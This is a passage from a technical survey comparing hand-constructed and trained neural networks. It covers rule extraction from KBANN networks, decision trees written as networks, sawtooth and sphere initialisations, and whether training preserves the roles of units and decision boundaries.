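After training, the weights are no longer multiples of 4. The simplest way to recover rules from a unit, which Towell and Shavlik call the SUBSET method, is to look for every combination of links strong enough to exceed the unit's threshold. The number of combinations doubles with each additional link, and the resulting rules are repetitive. Many of the rules were fragments of a single statement of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true", so Towell and Shavlik wrote a program that looks for such statements directly.

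Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrate the program on a unit Z that has seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9. It works in six steps:

1. Group the links by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here, the links from A, C and F have weights near 6.1, and the other four have weights near 1.1.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
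3. Remove any group that cannot affect the answer. The four light links add at most 4.4. Together with one heavy link they reach 10.5, which is still below the threshold, while two heavy links reach 12.2 without any help. The light links therefore never matter. In less clear-cut cases, the program keeps a group only if removing it would change the unit's answer on some training example.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, using a steeper sigmoid, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit switches on.
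5. Write the unit as a weighted rule. Z is true if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F is more than 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule where possible. This one becomes "Z if at least 2 of A, C and F". If the simplified version would need more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted one.

### The tests on DNA

The main tests used two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the expression of a gene begins. Half of the 106 examples were promoters, but the starting rules, taken from the biological literature, classified all 106 as non-promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and those it cuts out when making a protein. The starting rules for this problem classified 61% of the examples correctly.

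The extracted promoter rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from on examples not used in training, and the splice-junction rules were slightly more accurate than their networks. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes many small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training set.

Rules can be accurate without describing the network faithfully. On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But on the examples that the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time. These last two figures rest on few examples, since the networks made few mistakes on their training data. Still, they are a serious problem for inspection, because someone who reads the rules to find out where the network goes wrong will mostly be reading about a different and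 better classifier.

Towell and Shavlik judged readability by counting rules and conditions and by looking at the rules. They did not test the rules on readers. They called the promoter rules "somewhat murky" but far more comprehensible than the network's 3,000 links. A typical murky rule counts the letters that match each of three patterns, multiplies each count by that pattern's weight, and compares the total with 10.

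SUBSET extracted 322 rules with a total of 1,582 conditions from the same promoter networks. Both methods used networks with the same comprehensible starting point, so much of the improvement in readability must come from the M-of-N method.

### Did the units keep their jobs?

The program labels each extracted rule with the name its unit had in the original rules. This is only justified if training has not changed what the unit stands for, which Towell and Shavlik say they assume. They report that the meanings were usually "quite stable" in the trained networks they examined, but they give no measurement of stability. They also cite a 1986 paper by Richard Sutton as a reason to doubt that the assumption holds in general.

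One of the original rules for the region about 35 letters before the start of a gene required all six letters of the sequence CTTGAC. A rule extracted from the trained network for the same region accepts any three of five of those letters, in the same positions. The unit still detects roughly the same sequence, so its label is reasonable, but the builder's notes would misdescribe its test. The trained network entirely ignored the conclusion of another group of rules, about the twist of the DNA helix. Other rule-correcting systems also dropped or rarely used these rules, which suggests that the rules were wrong.

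According to Towell and Shavlik, the meanings of units often shift greatly when the starting rules lack a concept that the task requires, because training adapts an existing unit to represent it. They proposed discouraging these shifts by adding a penalty to the loss for each weight's distance from its starting value. They expected this to make trained networks easier to interpret, but did not use it in the experiments they report. The same paper lists as a limitation of KBANN that, after training, what it has learned is "incomprehensible to humans" without a further step such as rule extraction.

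A better test of extraction needs a task whose correct rules are known. The MONKS problems are artificial classification tasks with 432 possible examples, each described by six features such as head shape and jacket colour. Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules in various ways, built networks from the damaged versions, and increased the number of training examples until the network and the extracted rules classified all 432 correctly.

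In the first problem, the M-of-N program recovered the original rules exactly for four of five kinds of damage, and in the fifth it added some useless conditions. The second problem asks whether exactly two of six statements are true. For seven of fifteen kinds of damage, the network could not fit its training examples, although a randomly initialised network could learn the problem reliably from 47% of the examples. A bad set of starting rules can therefore be worse than none. Whenever the program did learn the second problem, it extracted the correct rules.

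### The missing comparison with random starts

Towell and Shavlik ran several comparisons of KBANN with randomly initialised networks, but measured only accuracy and training effort. The most careful comparison used pairs of networks with identical units and links, one with weights from the promoter rules and the other with random weights within 0.5 of zero. Over 110 repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, the network with random weights made more errors on new examples and took longer to train.

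KBANN's advantage was largest when there were few training examples. With about 15 examples, KBANN came within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. On splice junctions with the largest training set, the ordinary network was about two points better.

We can't tell from these experiments which network was easier to read. Towell and Shavlik could have settled this by running the M-of-N program on both networks in each pair, but they restricted it to KBANN networks because they thought randomly configured ones violate its assumptions. For example, the program treats every unit as either on or off, and training from a random start may not produce such units.

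The closest thing to a direct comparison is between units within a single network. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added hidden units with random weights near zero to a splice-junction network. After training, the units built from rules almost always had outputs near 0 or 1. The added units did so less reliably, and the researchers sometimes had to steepen these units' sigmoids during training before extraction would work. They also had to reverse the signs in some of them to remove double negatives, and the added units had no names.

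This supports the idea that construction makes units easier to read, but the difference was modest. The added units also produced short rules, with at most six conditions each in a typical set. Fourteen of the twenty conditions in that set reappeared in at least six of the other nine training runs. The researchers had limited each added unit's connections to a stretch of 20 letters and a single output. This limit, which was unrelated to the starting weights, probably made the added units easier to interpret.

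### A decision tree written as a network

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the class. In an ordinary tree, each question concerns one feature, as in Lipton's blood-pressure example. In an oblique tree, each question is whether the input lies on a given side of a hyperplane, which is what a gate computes.

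*A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-Set Classification* (Hajnal, 2026) uses the correspondence between decision trees and neural networks to build networks of step gates that classify every training example correctly. The first hidden layer has a gate for each question in the tree, the second has a unit for each leaf, and each output unit computes an OR over the leaves of one class.

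The diagonal strip from the XOR example makes a tree with three leaves. The tree first tests whether s, the sum of the two inputs, is above 1/2. If not, the input belongs to class 0. If so, the tree tests whether s is above 3/2, and the input belongs to class 0 if it is and class 1 if it isn't. A leaf unit has a weight of 1 for each test that must be true to reach that leaf, −1 for each that must be false, and 0 for each test not on the path. Its bias is 0.5 minus the number of weights equal to 1.

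| Leaf | Weight from "s > 1/2" | Weight from "s > 3/2" | Bias | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the strip | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| In the strip | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Above the strip | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |

For an input with s = 1, the gates give 1 and 0. The three leaf units receive −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so only the strip's unit switches on. In general, the correct leaf receives exactly 0.5, and each gate output that doesn't match the path to another leaf subtracts 1 from that leaf's total. The final layer is an output unit with weights of 1 from its own leaves and a bias of −0.5.

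Ishwar Sethi published essentially the same mapping in 1990 in *Entropy Nets*, with layers named partitioning, ANDing and ORing. Hajnal found Sethi's paper after developing the method independently, and credits it. Hajnal adds a procedure that grows the tree until it separates every pair of training examples from different classes.

To choose a question, the algorithm uses a standard method such as logistic regression to fit a hyperplane between each class and all the others. It shifts each hyperplane to the position that separates the most pairs of examples from different classes, then keeps the best one. It repeats the process on each side until every group contains only one class. The resulting network is constructed, but a fitting procedure chose every hyperplane without anyone knowing in advance what it should mean.

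### Reading 278 hyperplanes

Hajnal tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. With logistic regression, the network had 278 gates, 279 leaf units and 10 outputs, and it classified 100% of the training images correctly. This result confirms that the program works, but it was nearly inevitable because the algorithm stops only when every leaf is pure. Hajnal puts generalisation outside the paper's scope and reports no accuracy on new images.

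The paper also compares its networks with a naive construction, which uses a separate hyperplane for every pair of training examples from different classes. It estimates that the naive construction would need more than 300,000 neurons to recognise a single digit. But a typical digit has about 6,000 images and the other digits have 54,000 between them, which makes about 320 million pairs. The saving is therefore about a thousand times larger than the paper suggests. For single digits, logistic regression needed between 11 and 51 hyperplanes.

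Hajnal says the match between neurons and tree nodes "enhances interpretability and explainability". There is a good case for this, because exactly one leaf unit switches on for any image, and its weights show which questions led there and what answers they required. A balanced tree with 279 leaves would need only about eight questions per image. One can also display the 784 weights of each question as a picture of which pixels count for and against. Once the 278 answers are known, the rest of the calculation is clear.

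But the questions themselves are hard to understand. The first layer contains 217,952 pixel weights, and answering one question by hand takes 784 multiplications. Hajnal does not report how long the paths are, and they could be much longer than eight, because the algorithm tries to split off large single-class groups early, which tends to make a tree lopsided. Near the bottom of the tree, a hyperplane may exist only to separate a few badly written digits from a few others. We could then describe exactly what the unit does but learn nothing general about digits. Lipton had this kind of tree in mind when denying that trees are intrinsically interpretable.

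In Lipton's terms, the network is not simulatable, and it is decomposable only above its first layer. The tree makes decisions easy to trace, which helps in finding the gate responsible for an error, but it doesn't show why a gate's hyperplane lies where it does. Hajnal did not test whether people could use the tree for either purpose. The network that recognises only the digit 1 has 11 hyperplanes, so it would be a more promising place to start than the full network.

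### Trees as a starting point for training

Hajnal's network is finished once the program has built it. In *Sparse Tree-based Initialization for Neural Networks* (2022), Lutz, Arnould and colleagues instead use trees to set a network's starting weights, then train all the weights. They worked with tabular data, such as census records and house prices, where tree-based methods usually do better than neural networks.

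They first fitted either a random forest, which averages many independently grown trees, or gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They then encoded the trees' questions in the network's first layer and the leaves in its second, and gave the remaining layers random weights. To make training possible, they replaced the step function with tanh(az), a smooth curve from −1 to 1 that becomes more like a step as the strength a increases.

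On nine of ten datasets, starting a network from a random forest or gradient boosting nearly always gave better final predictions than starting from random weights. On the tenth, there was little difference. On the housing data, for example, the mean squared error was 0.206 for the network started from gradient boosting and 0.258 for the one started from random weights. Neither network was small, with about 8.4 million parameters in the first and 2.5 million in the second.

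A network built from trees has mostly zero weights in its first two layers, because each question uses one feature and each leaf depends only on the questions above it. Lutz and colleagues report that training preserves this sparsity, which is the important finding for whether the units keep their original functions. They compared histograms of all the weights in a layer before and after training. The histograms kept their shape when the network started from trees, whereas with a random start the first two layers went from a flat distribution to a bell shape around zero.

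A histogram shows how many weights have each value, but not which weights they are. Suppose training changed the weights of the strip's leaf unit from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. The histogram would be identical, but the unit would never switch on, because s would have to be both at most 1/2 and above 3/2. Lutz and colleagues also plotted their histograms on a logarithmic scale, which makes a large change in a tall bar look small. Their results are good evidence that most weights stay near zero, but weaker evidence that these are the same weights that started there. Comparing each weight with its starting value would have shown whether they are.

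Some units did not work as designed even before training. Lutz and colleagues chose the strengths by searching for good predictions, which gave the leaf units a strength of only 0.075 in the housing network that started from a random forest. At that strength, a leaf unit outputs about 0.04 instead of 1 when the input has reached its leaf, and about −0.11 instead of −1 when one answer on the path is wrong. The unit has the right connections but barely acts as a switch. The strengths that help a network predict well after training are evidently different from those that would make it a faithful copy of the trees.

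### A network that remains a tree

A network's architecture can force it to keep the structure of a decision tree during training. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) describes such a network, called DTSemNet. Its only trainable weights are those of the hyperplanes, one for each question in the tree. The other weights are fixed at 1, −1 or 0 and encode the tree's shape.

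For each question i in the tree, the network computes a signed score zᵢ, which is positive if the answer is yes. Two ReLU units then compute max(0, zᵢ) and max(0, −zᵢ), so one equals the size of the score and the other is zero. Each leaf adds up these values over all the questions, but for questions on its own path, it omits the unit for the answer that leads away from it. The units omitted from the correct leaf's total are all zero, while every other leaf's total omits the score of at least one question. The correct leaf therefore always has the highest total, and the network gives exactly the same answer as the tree.

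In the strip example, an input with s = 1 gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The leaf for the strip gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and each of the other two leaves gets 0.5. The argument holds for any position of the two lines, so the network is still a tree after every step of gradient descent.

This guarantees that each unit keeps its place in the tree, but the unit's meaning can change because its hyperplane can move anywhere. On MNIST, a tree eight questions deep classified about 96% of the test images correctly. Such a tree has up to 255 hyperplanes, close to the 278 in Hajnal's network, and is as easy to trace as that network and as hard to understand at the level of pixels. In this case, training can produce a network as readable as a constructed one, provided that the architecture enforces it. This favours the rival view that constraints matter more than where the weights came from.

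### When training finds the tree by itself

Training can also place gates where a builder would have put them, even when nothing forces it to. Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*. They generated labels from an oblique tree, so they knew the ground truth, then trained a randomly initialised network on the labelled points and examined where its gates ended up.

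In an ordinary ReLU network, this would be hard to measure, because the creases made by later layers can bend. Banerjee and colleagues designed an architecture, the deep linearly gated network, in which every gate in every layer is a flat hyperplane in the input space. One part of the network sets which gates are open, and another sets how much each path through the open gates contributes to the output. Anyone can therefore list all the hyperplanes where the output may jump.

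The tree had 15 questions about inputs with 100 coordinates, and the network had 80 gates. To compare two hyperplanes, Banerjee and colleagues scaled their normals to length 1, pointed them in whichever directions bring them closest, and measured the distance between them. By this measure, perpendicular hyperplanes are about 1.41 apart. Before training, the nearest gate to each of the tree's hyperplanes was 1.17 to 1.28 away. After training on 30,000 points, it was 0.05 to 0.10 away, an angle of about three to six degrees.

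More gates ended up near the tree's first question than near any other, with 13 of the 80 within 0.3 of it. This is surprising because the tree was balanced so that the answer to this question alone gives almost no information about the label, which is why standard algorithms that grow a tree one question at a time fail on such data. Banerjee and colleagues also rebuilt an accurate tree from the trained weights by taking the largest cluster of hyperplanes as the first question, splitting the data there, and repeating the process with new networks on each part.

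So a gate can acquire a clear geometric role through training, without being constructed to have one. However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because a tree had produced the labels and the architecture kept every gate flat. Even then, 44 of the 80 gates were not within 0.3 of any of the tree's hyperplanes, and an analyst who didn't know the tree would have had to work out which gates mattered. A constructed network comes with that information, at least at the start.

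Banerjee and colleagues conjecture that places where the labels change attract a network's gates during training. If this is true of other architectures, a prescribed gate should tend to stay in place if the labels change there, and one placed according to a mistaken rule should tend to drift away or lose its influence. The promoter networks fit this pattern, since their rules about binding sites survived in a looser form and their rules about the helix did not. It would also mean that a builder's notes are most likely to remain accurate where training from a random start could have found the same gates.

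## The sawtooth and the sphere, two shapes given to ReLU networks before training

In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, training from a random start put some gates close to where a builder would have put them. By contrast, training from a random start is very unlikely to find the weights for a sawtooth, even though a small ReLU network can compute one exactly. Researchers have built sawtooths into networks before training to get many linear regions from few units, and spheres to establish which side of a surface is the inside. Training then changed the two shapes in different ways.

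### Folding an interval in half

The sawtooth starts with a triangle. Two ReLU units can compute

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Now feed the result into a second copy of T. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a full triangle. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) covers the interval again in reverse, and the second copy traces another triangle. Each further layer doubles the number of linear pieces, so d layers produce 2^d of them. Ten layers use only 20 hidden units and give 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units, because each unit adds at most one crease.

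*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this as folding. A layer maps different regions of its input space to the same outputs, so whatever the later layers compute applies to all of those regions.

Thresholding the ten-layer sawtooth at 1/2 gives a classifier with 1,024 boundary points but a short description: an input belongs to class 1 exactly when the tenth and eleventh digits after the point in its binary expansion differ. This works because each fold removes the first digit and, if that digit was 1, flips all the others, which doesn't affect whether two neighbouring digits differ. A network with many pieces can therefore be easy to understand for someone who knows how it was built, although the number of pieces can still mean that proofs about it take a lot of computation.

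### How much error the pieces tolerate

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a slightly different version of the sawtooth network, and most of the pieces disappeared. They also proved that, in a randomly initialised network, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. When they trained networks on handwritten digits, the count started at about one piece per unit, dipped early in training and then recovered, but never moved far from its starting value. At about one piece per unit, 20 random units would give roughly 20 pieces, compared with the sawtooth's 1,024.

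Montúfar and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about noise. They argue that any network with finitely many linear regions keeps at least as many when its weights change by less than some ε, because each region has a positive volume and the output changes continuously with the weights. But ε can be different for each network, and they don't calculate how it depends on depth, which we can do by hand for the sawtooth.

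Suppose the output weights in every layer, 2 and −4, both shrink by a fraction δ. Each peak then reaches only 1 − δ. The next layer turns this peak into a valley, which should touch 0 but stops at about 2δ. Each further layer roughly doubles the gap, to 4δ, then 8δ, and so on. A layer can fold a piece only if the piece passes through 1/2, so once the bottom of a valley has risen above 1/2, the pieces on either side of it don't fold in the next layer. For three or more layers, all 2^d pieces survive if

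δ · (2(1 − δ))^(d−2) < 1/2.

In a deep network, this means that δ must be less than about 1/2^(d−1), so the tolerance roughly halves with each extra layer.

| Layers | Pieces | Largest shortfall that keeps them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.20% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00019% |

Beyond this limit, the pieces disappear gradually. With ten layers, a shortfall of 5% leaves 838 of the 1,024 pieces, and a shortfall of 20% leaves 286. Noise of 0.1 can easily cause a 20% shortfall. For example, moving a layer's crease from 1/2 to 0.4 without adjusting its output weights lowers the peak to 0.8. Random noise has less regular effects than a uniform shortfall, because a peak that is too high loses no pieces and errors in different layers can partly cancel. Still, the calculation shows how both results can be right, since some amount of noise is always safe, but in a deep sawtooth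 that amount is far smaller than 0.1.

If a peak moves sideways to another point a between 0 and 1, the output weights can change so that the triangle still reaches 1 at a and returns to 0 at x = 1. Both sides of the triangle then still cover the full interval from 0 to 1, so the number of pieces still doubles.

### Training only the peaks

In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025) use this freedom to train a network without losing any pieces. They describe each layer's triangle by the position of its peak, a, and calculate the output weights from a as 1/a and −1/(a(1 − a)). Gradient descent adjusts only the peak positions, so a network with d layers has 2^d pieces throughout this phase of training.

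The network's output is a smooth-looking curve instead of a sawtooth. Each layer has two extra units, one that adds up the waves from successive layers and one that supplies a bias. With every peak at 1/2, the sum

x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …

approaches x² as the number of layers grows. Other peak positions give other curves. Milkert and colleagues prove that the slope of the limiting curve can be continuous only if the waves shrink at a rate determined by the peaks. When they enforce this rule, the peaks determine the whole network.

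After this phase, they remove the constraint and train all the weights as usual. They tested the method on networks four units wide with five hidden layers, which they trained for 1,000 epochs to reproduce simple curves from 500 evenly spaced points. The table gives the lowest mean squared error from 30 runs of each kind.

| Curve | Random start | Constructed start, ordinary training | Constructed start, peaks trained first |
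|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.63 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.86 × 10⁻⁸ |
| x¹¹ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Quarter of a sine wave | 4.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.06 × 10⁻⁸ |
| tanh(3x) | 5.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.82 × 10⁻⁸ |

On x³, the constructed start reduced the error by a factor of about 28, and training the peaks first reduced it by a further factor of 10. On x¹¹, the constructed start made little difference until Milkert and colleagues also constrained the training. Preserving the pieces was not the only reason for the improvement, however. In another version, they preserved the pieces but let the sizes of the waves vary freely, and the best error on x³ was 1.64 × 10⁻⁷, about twice as high as with the smoothness rule. (They emphasise the best runs because about half of the randomly initialised networks collapsed, with every unit in some layer stuck at zero.)

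The extra pieces also reduced the error between training points. With ten training points, the best error on unseen points of x³ fell from 2.41 × 10⁻⁴ for a random start to 5.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the constrained one.

Milkert and colleagues explain why gradient descent has trouble creating pieces on its own. A unit adds a crease only where its input crosses zero. If the input stays well away from zero, a tiny change to the weights produces no crossing, so the gradient contains no information about how to add a crease. By the same reasoning, nothing in the gradient specifically discourages training from removing one.

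They note that when they release the constraint, the network is in a neighbourhood of weights where all 2^d pieces can remain. The calculation above suggests that this neighbourhood is fairly large for five layers but would be tiny for twenty. In one example with two inputs, they released the constraint halfway through training, and a plot of the final surface shows many more linear regions than one for an ordinary network. This suggests that many of the pieces remained, though counting them before and after the release would be better evidence.

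Long training can also remove pieces. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the density of creases near the data dropped late in training, as the network became more resistant to small adversarial changes in its inputs. Losing pieces therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training has damaged a network.

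Milkert and colleagues also replaced the final layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, with many copies of their construction and retrained those layers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The constructed version was ahead early in training, but the two finished with similar accuracy. The early lead is hard to interpret because the ordinary network used a learning rate ten times higher.

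They explain the similar results by suggesting that ordinary training is already very good at classification, which may not require very precise decision boundaries. As evidence, they report that releasing the constraint didn't seem to matter on ImageNet, although it was critical for the curves.

These experiments all measure error, and none tests whether anyone can read the networks. The constraint might help, because under the smoothness rule a handful of peak positions describe the whole network, whereas an ordinary network of the same shape has 93 weights and biases. But the output is still hard to predict from the peaks, because moving the first peak shifts most of the creases made by later layers. After the release, a reader would also have to check whether each layer still computed a triangle.

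### A sphere made from random weights

*SAL* (Atzmon and Lipman, 2019) trains networks to represent the surfaces of three-dimensional objects. The network takes a point's coordinates and should output a negative number inside the object and a positive number outside. The surface is where the output is zero, so it is the decision boundary of a classifier with the classes "inside" and "outside". *SAL* initializes the network so that this boundary is a sphere before training.

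For a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, the recipe is:

1. Draw every hidden weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Set the hidden biases to 0.
3. Set every output weight to √(2π)/(σk).
4. Set the output bias to −r, where r is the radius of the sphere.

The output is then approximately ‖x‖ − r, where ‖x‖ is the distance from x to the centre. The input to each hidden unit is a sum of the coordinates of x multiplied by random weights. This sum is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ‖x‖ whatever the direction of x. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the unit's average output is σ‖x‖/√(2π). Adding up the outputs of k such units and multiplying by the output weight gives approximately ‖x‖.

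The approximation improves with width. In any given direction, the typical error with k units is about 1.46/√k of ‖x‖, or 15% with 100 units and 6.5% with 512. For deeper networks, Atzmon and Lipman scale the random weights so that the earlier layers approximately preserve the length of their input, and the last hidden layer then measures this length.

This recipe prescribes a boundary without giving any hidden unit an individual role. In Chu and Kuo's disc, each gate's line touches the disc at a known place. Here, every unit's plane passes through the centre, and the sphere appears only when the network adds up all the units. Sampling a new set of hidden weights would produce almost the same sphere. So the argument that a constructed network is readable because each weight has a known purpose doesn't apply to these hidden weights, even before training.

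The recipe does, however, need far fewer gates than a construction that gives each face its own. In three dimensions, 512 planes through the centre divide space into 261,634 regions, and the approximate sphere has one flat face in each. Chu and Kuo's construction would need 261,634 gates for the same number of faces.

### Keeping the inside negative

Atzmon and Lipman expect training to deform the sphere into the shape of the object, but they want to preserve the sign, negative inside and positive outside. The sign matters because their data are raw scans, which give locations on the surface without indicating which side is the inside.

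The loss therefore ignores the sign of the output and compares only its size, |f(x)|, with the distance from each sampled point x to the nearest part of the scan. In one dimension, if the scan is a single point x₀, both |x − x₀| and x − x₀ have zero loss. But only x − x₀ changes sign at x₀ and so separates an inside from an outside.

Starting from a sphere favours the solution with a change of sign. To reach the other solution, training would have to raise the output from negative to positive throughout the interior. The output would then pass through zero at points far from the surface, where a zero output gives a large loss. This barrier preserves the sign, but the loss has no comparable term to preserve the role of a gate in Chu and Kuo's network.

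Atzmon and Lipman tested the method on scans of ten people in many poses. On scans not used in training, the median distance from the reconstructed surface to the scan was nearly 400 times smaller than for networks trained with estimated inside and outside labels. It was slightly smaller than for AtlasNet, a method that builds surfaces from patches. This distance runs only from the reconstruction to the scan, so it doesn't penalise missing parts. In tests on other objects, the method missed thin parts, including pieces of a chair back and the wheels of a plane. Atzmon and Lipman report no runs without the sphere, so these results don't show how much the starting shape contributed.

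*DiGS* (Ben-Shabat, Hewa Koneputugodage and Gould, 2021) adapts the sphere to SIREN, a network with sine activation functions. A perfect sphere would leave the network without the rapid oscillations it needs for fine detail, so the paper makes the sphere slightly noisy. It also adds to the loss a penalty that favours smooth surfaces early in training.

A SIREN network initialised in the usual way outputs values close to zero everywhere. When Ben-Shabat and colleagues trained such a network without information about which way the surface faces, it quickly fitted the scanned points with several patches of surface, but the inside and outside were inconsistent between patches. Further training did not fully correct this, and the result included "ghost" surfaces where the object had none.

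To measure the effect of each change, they reconstructed five scanned objects and recorded the largest gap between the reconstructed and true surfaces. The gap averaged 7.67 for the ordinary SIREN, 4.47 with the smoothness penalty, and 3.52 with both the penalty and the sphere. Adding the sphere reduced the gap on four of the five objects, with the largest drop from 2.77 to 0.91, and increased it on the fifth from 3.50 to 3.72. This is good evidence that the starting shape matters, but the penalty accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement.

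A spherical start also doesn't guarantee the correct inside and outside. On ShapeNet, a collection of computer models of everyday objects, Ben-Shabat and colleagues measured a mean IoU of only 0.40 for SAL, which starts from a sphere. The ordinary SIREN scored 0.31 and their own method 0.94. Their method still produced large ghost surfaces around human bodies. They left out the spherical start when reconstructing a whole room because the room was so different from a sphere.

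### Directions that training leaves alone

Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, ask more generally which parts of a network's geometry training can change. For a given architecture, they measure how sensitive the output is to a small step in each direction of the input space, averaged over random initial weights and inputs. Their geometric invariance hypothesis is that training changes the geometry mainly in directions where this average sensitivity is high before training. They stress that this is a matter of degree, with less change in less sensitive directions.

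In one test, the two classes formed concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space, with only noise in the other coordinates. A fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, could learn the circular boundary regardless of the plane's orientation. ResNet18, a much larger image classifier, learned the boundary when both axes of the plane were sensitive directions. When one axis wasn't, ResNet18 used noise to fit the training examples and failed on new ones.

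If the hypothesis also holds for constructed networks, training could leave part of a prescribed boundary almost unchanged, whether that part is a deliberate safety limit or a mistake. But the hypothesis is about averages over random initializations, and a constructed network can have its own pattern of sensitivity. Movahedi and colleagues did not test networks with prescribed boundaries.

The architecture of a fully connected network does little to protect a prescribed boundary from change during training, because the network's average sensitivity at the start is the same in every direction. Movahedi and colleagues prove that in a wide, fully connected network with one hidden layer, the early changes follow the directions in which the training data vary most. The data therefore largely determine which parts of the boundary are at risk of changing.

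In images of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels near the edge are black, with a value of 0, in every training example. The gradient for a first-layer weight is multiplied by that weight's input, so it is always zero for weights attached to these pixels. Unless some other term in the loss shrinks them, those weights keep the values the designer gave them. They don't affect the network's output on the training images, but they could change it a great deal on an unusual image with bright edges.

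### Shape, sign and piece count

Whether training has preserved a prescribed boundary depends on which property we check. IoU compares shapes, so by that measure a sphere that training turns into a human body has not been preserved. The sign of the network's output may still correctly distinguish inside from outside, which we can test at chosen points in both regions.

Topology, which includes the number of separate surfaces and the holes through them, should be checked separately. If a sphere becomes a doughnut, it gains a hole and its centre ends up outside the shape. A small ghost surface also changes the topology but may barely affect the IoU.

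The number of linear pieces can change independently of all of these. When Milkert and colleagues train only the peaks, the creases move and the output changes, but the number of pieces stays the same. Subtracting max(0, s − 3) from the output of the XOR network adds a crease at s = 3 and raises the number of pieces from three to four. The decision boundary doesn't move, because the output is already well below the threshold at that crease.

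An unchanged piece count also doesn't show that the hidden units have kept their roles. After the constraint is released, a five-layer network could still have 32 pieces even if none of its layers computed a triangle. Checking what the layers compute would require plotting each layer's output against its input.

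## Solutions written by hand compared with those that training finds

Training can find part of a solution that someone designed by hand, as it did in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments. Hand construction then offers less of an advantage, because the designer's notes would also describe that part of the trained network. Researchers have looked for such matches by constructing a solution and checking whether training finds it, and by rebuilding parts of a trained network by hand.

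### Collapsing one class at a time

Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024), in *Interpretable global minima of deep ReLU neural networks on sequentially separable data*, calculate the weights of classifiers with zero training loss, whose output matches the label exactly on every training example. To show what a layer does, they translate its effect back into the input space. The layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where W is its weight matrix and b its biases. Subtracting b and then undoing W gives the truncation map,

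τ(x) = W⁺(ReLU(Wx + b) − b),

where W⁺ is the inverse of W, or a generalised inverse if W isn't square. The whole network then moves the data around in the input space, once per hidden layer, and finishes with a linear layer.

The simplest case is in the plane, with W the identity matrix and b = −p for some point p. The map then raises each coordinate of x that is below the corresponding coordinate of p to that value. Every point to the lower left of p moves to p, and every point to the upper right stays where it is. Elsewhere, only one coordinate changes. For example, with p at (0.5, 0.5), the point (2, 0) moves to (2, 0.5). Other weights turn and stretch the two quadrants into other wedges that meet at p, or into cones in higher dimensions, but the layer still collapses one of them to p and leaves the opposite one unchanged.

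Suppose there are three clusters, A around (0, 0), B around (5, 1) and C around (1, 5), and each coordinate of a point is within 0.4 of the same coordinate of its cluster's centre. Three layers with two ReLU units each can collapse the clusters one at a time. In this table, x₁ and x₂ are a point's coordinates after any earlier layers have moved it.

| Layer | Inputs to its two units | Cluster it collapses | Where the cluster goes |
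|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.5 | A | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | 3.5 − x₁ and 2 − x₁ + x₂ | B | (3.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | 3.5 − x₂ and 2 + x₁ − x₂ | C | (1.5, 3.5) |

At each layer, both inputs are negative for the cluster that collapses and positive for everything else. For example, the centre of B gives −1.5 and −2 at layer 2, while the centre of C gives 2.5 and 6. After layer 3, the dataset is three points that don't lie on one line, so a final linear layer with a bias can map them to any three labels.

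Each layer in this network has a clear job, but it is not obvious from the stored weights. Each layer receives the previous layer's output instead of a position in the plane, so its stored weights are its weights in the table multiplied by the inverse of the previous layer's. For layer 3, the stored weights are (1, −1) and (0, −1), whereas the table has (0, −1) and (1, −1). A reader has to multiply the layers together to recover the lines.

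### The general theorem and its limits

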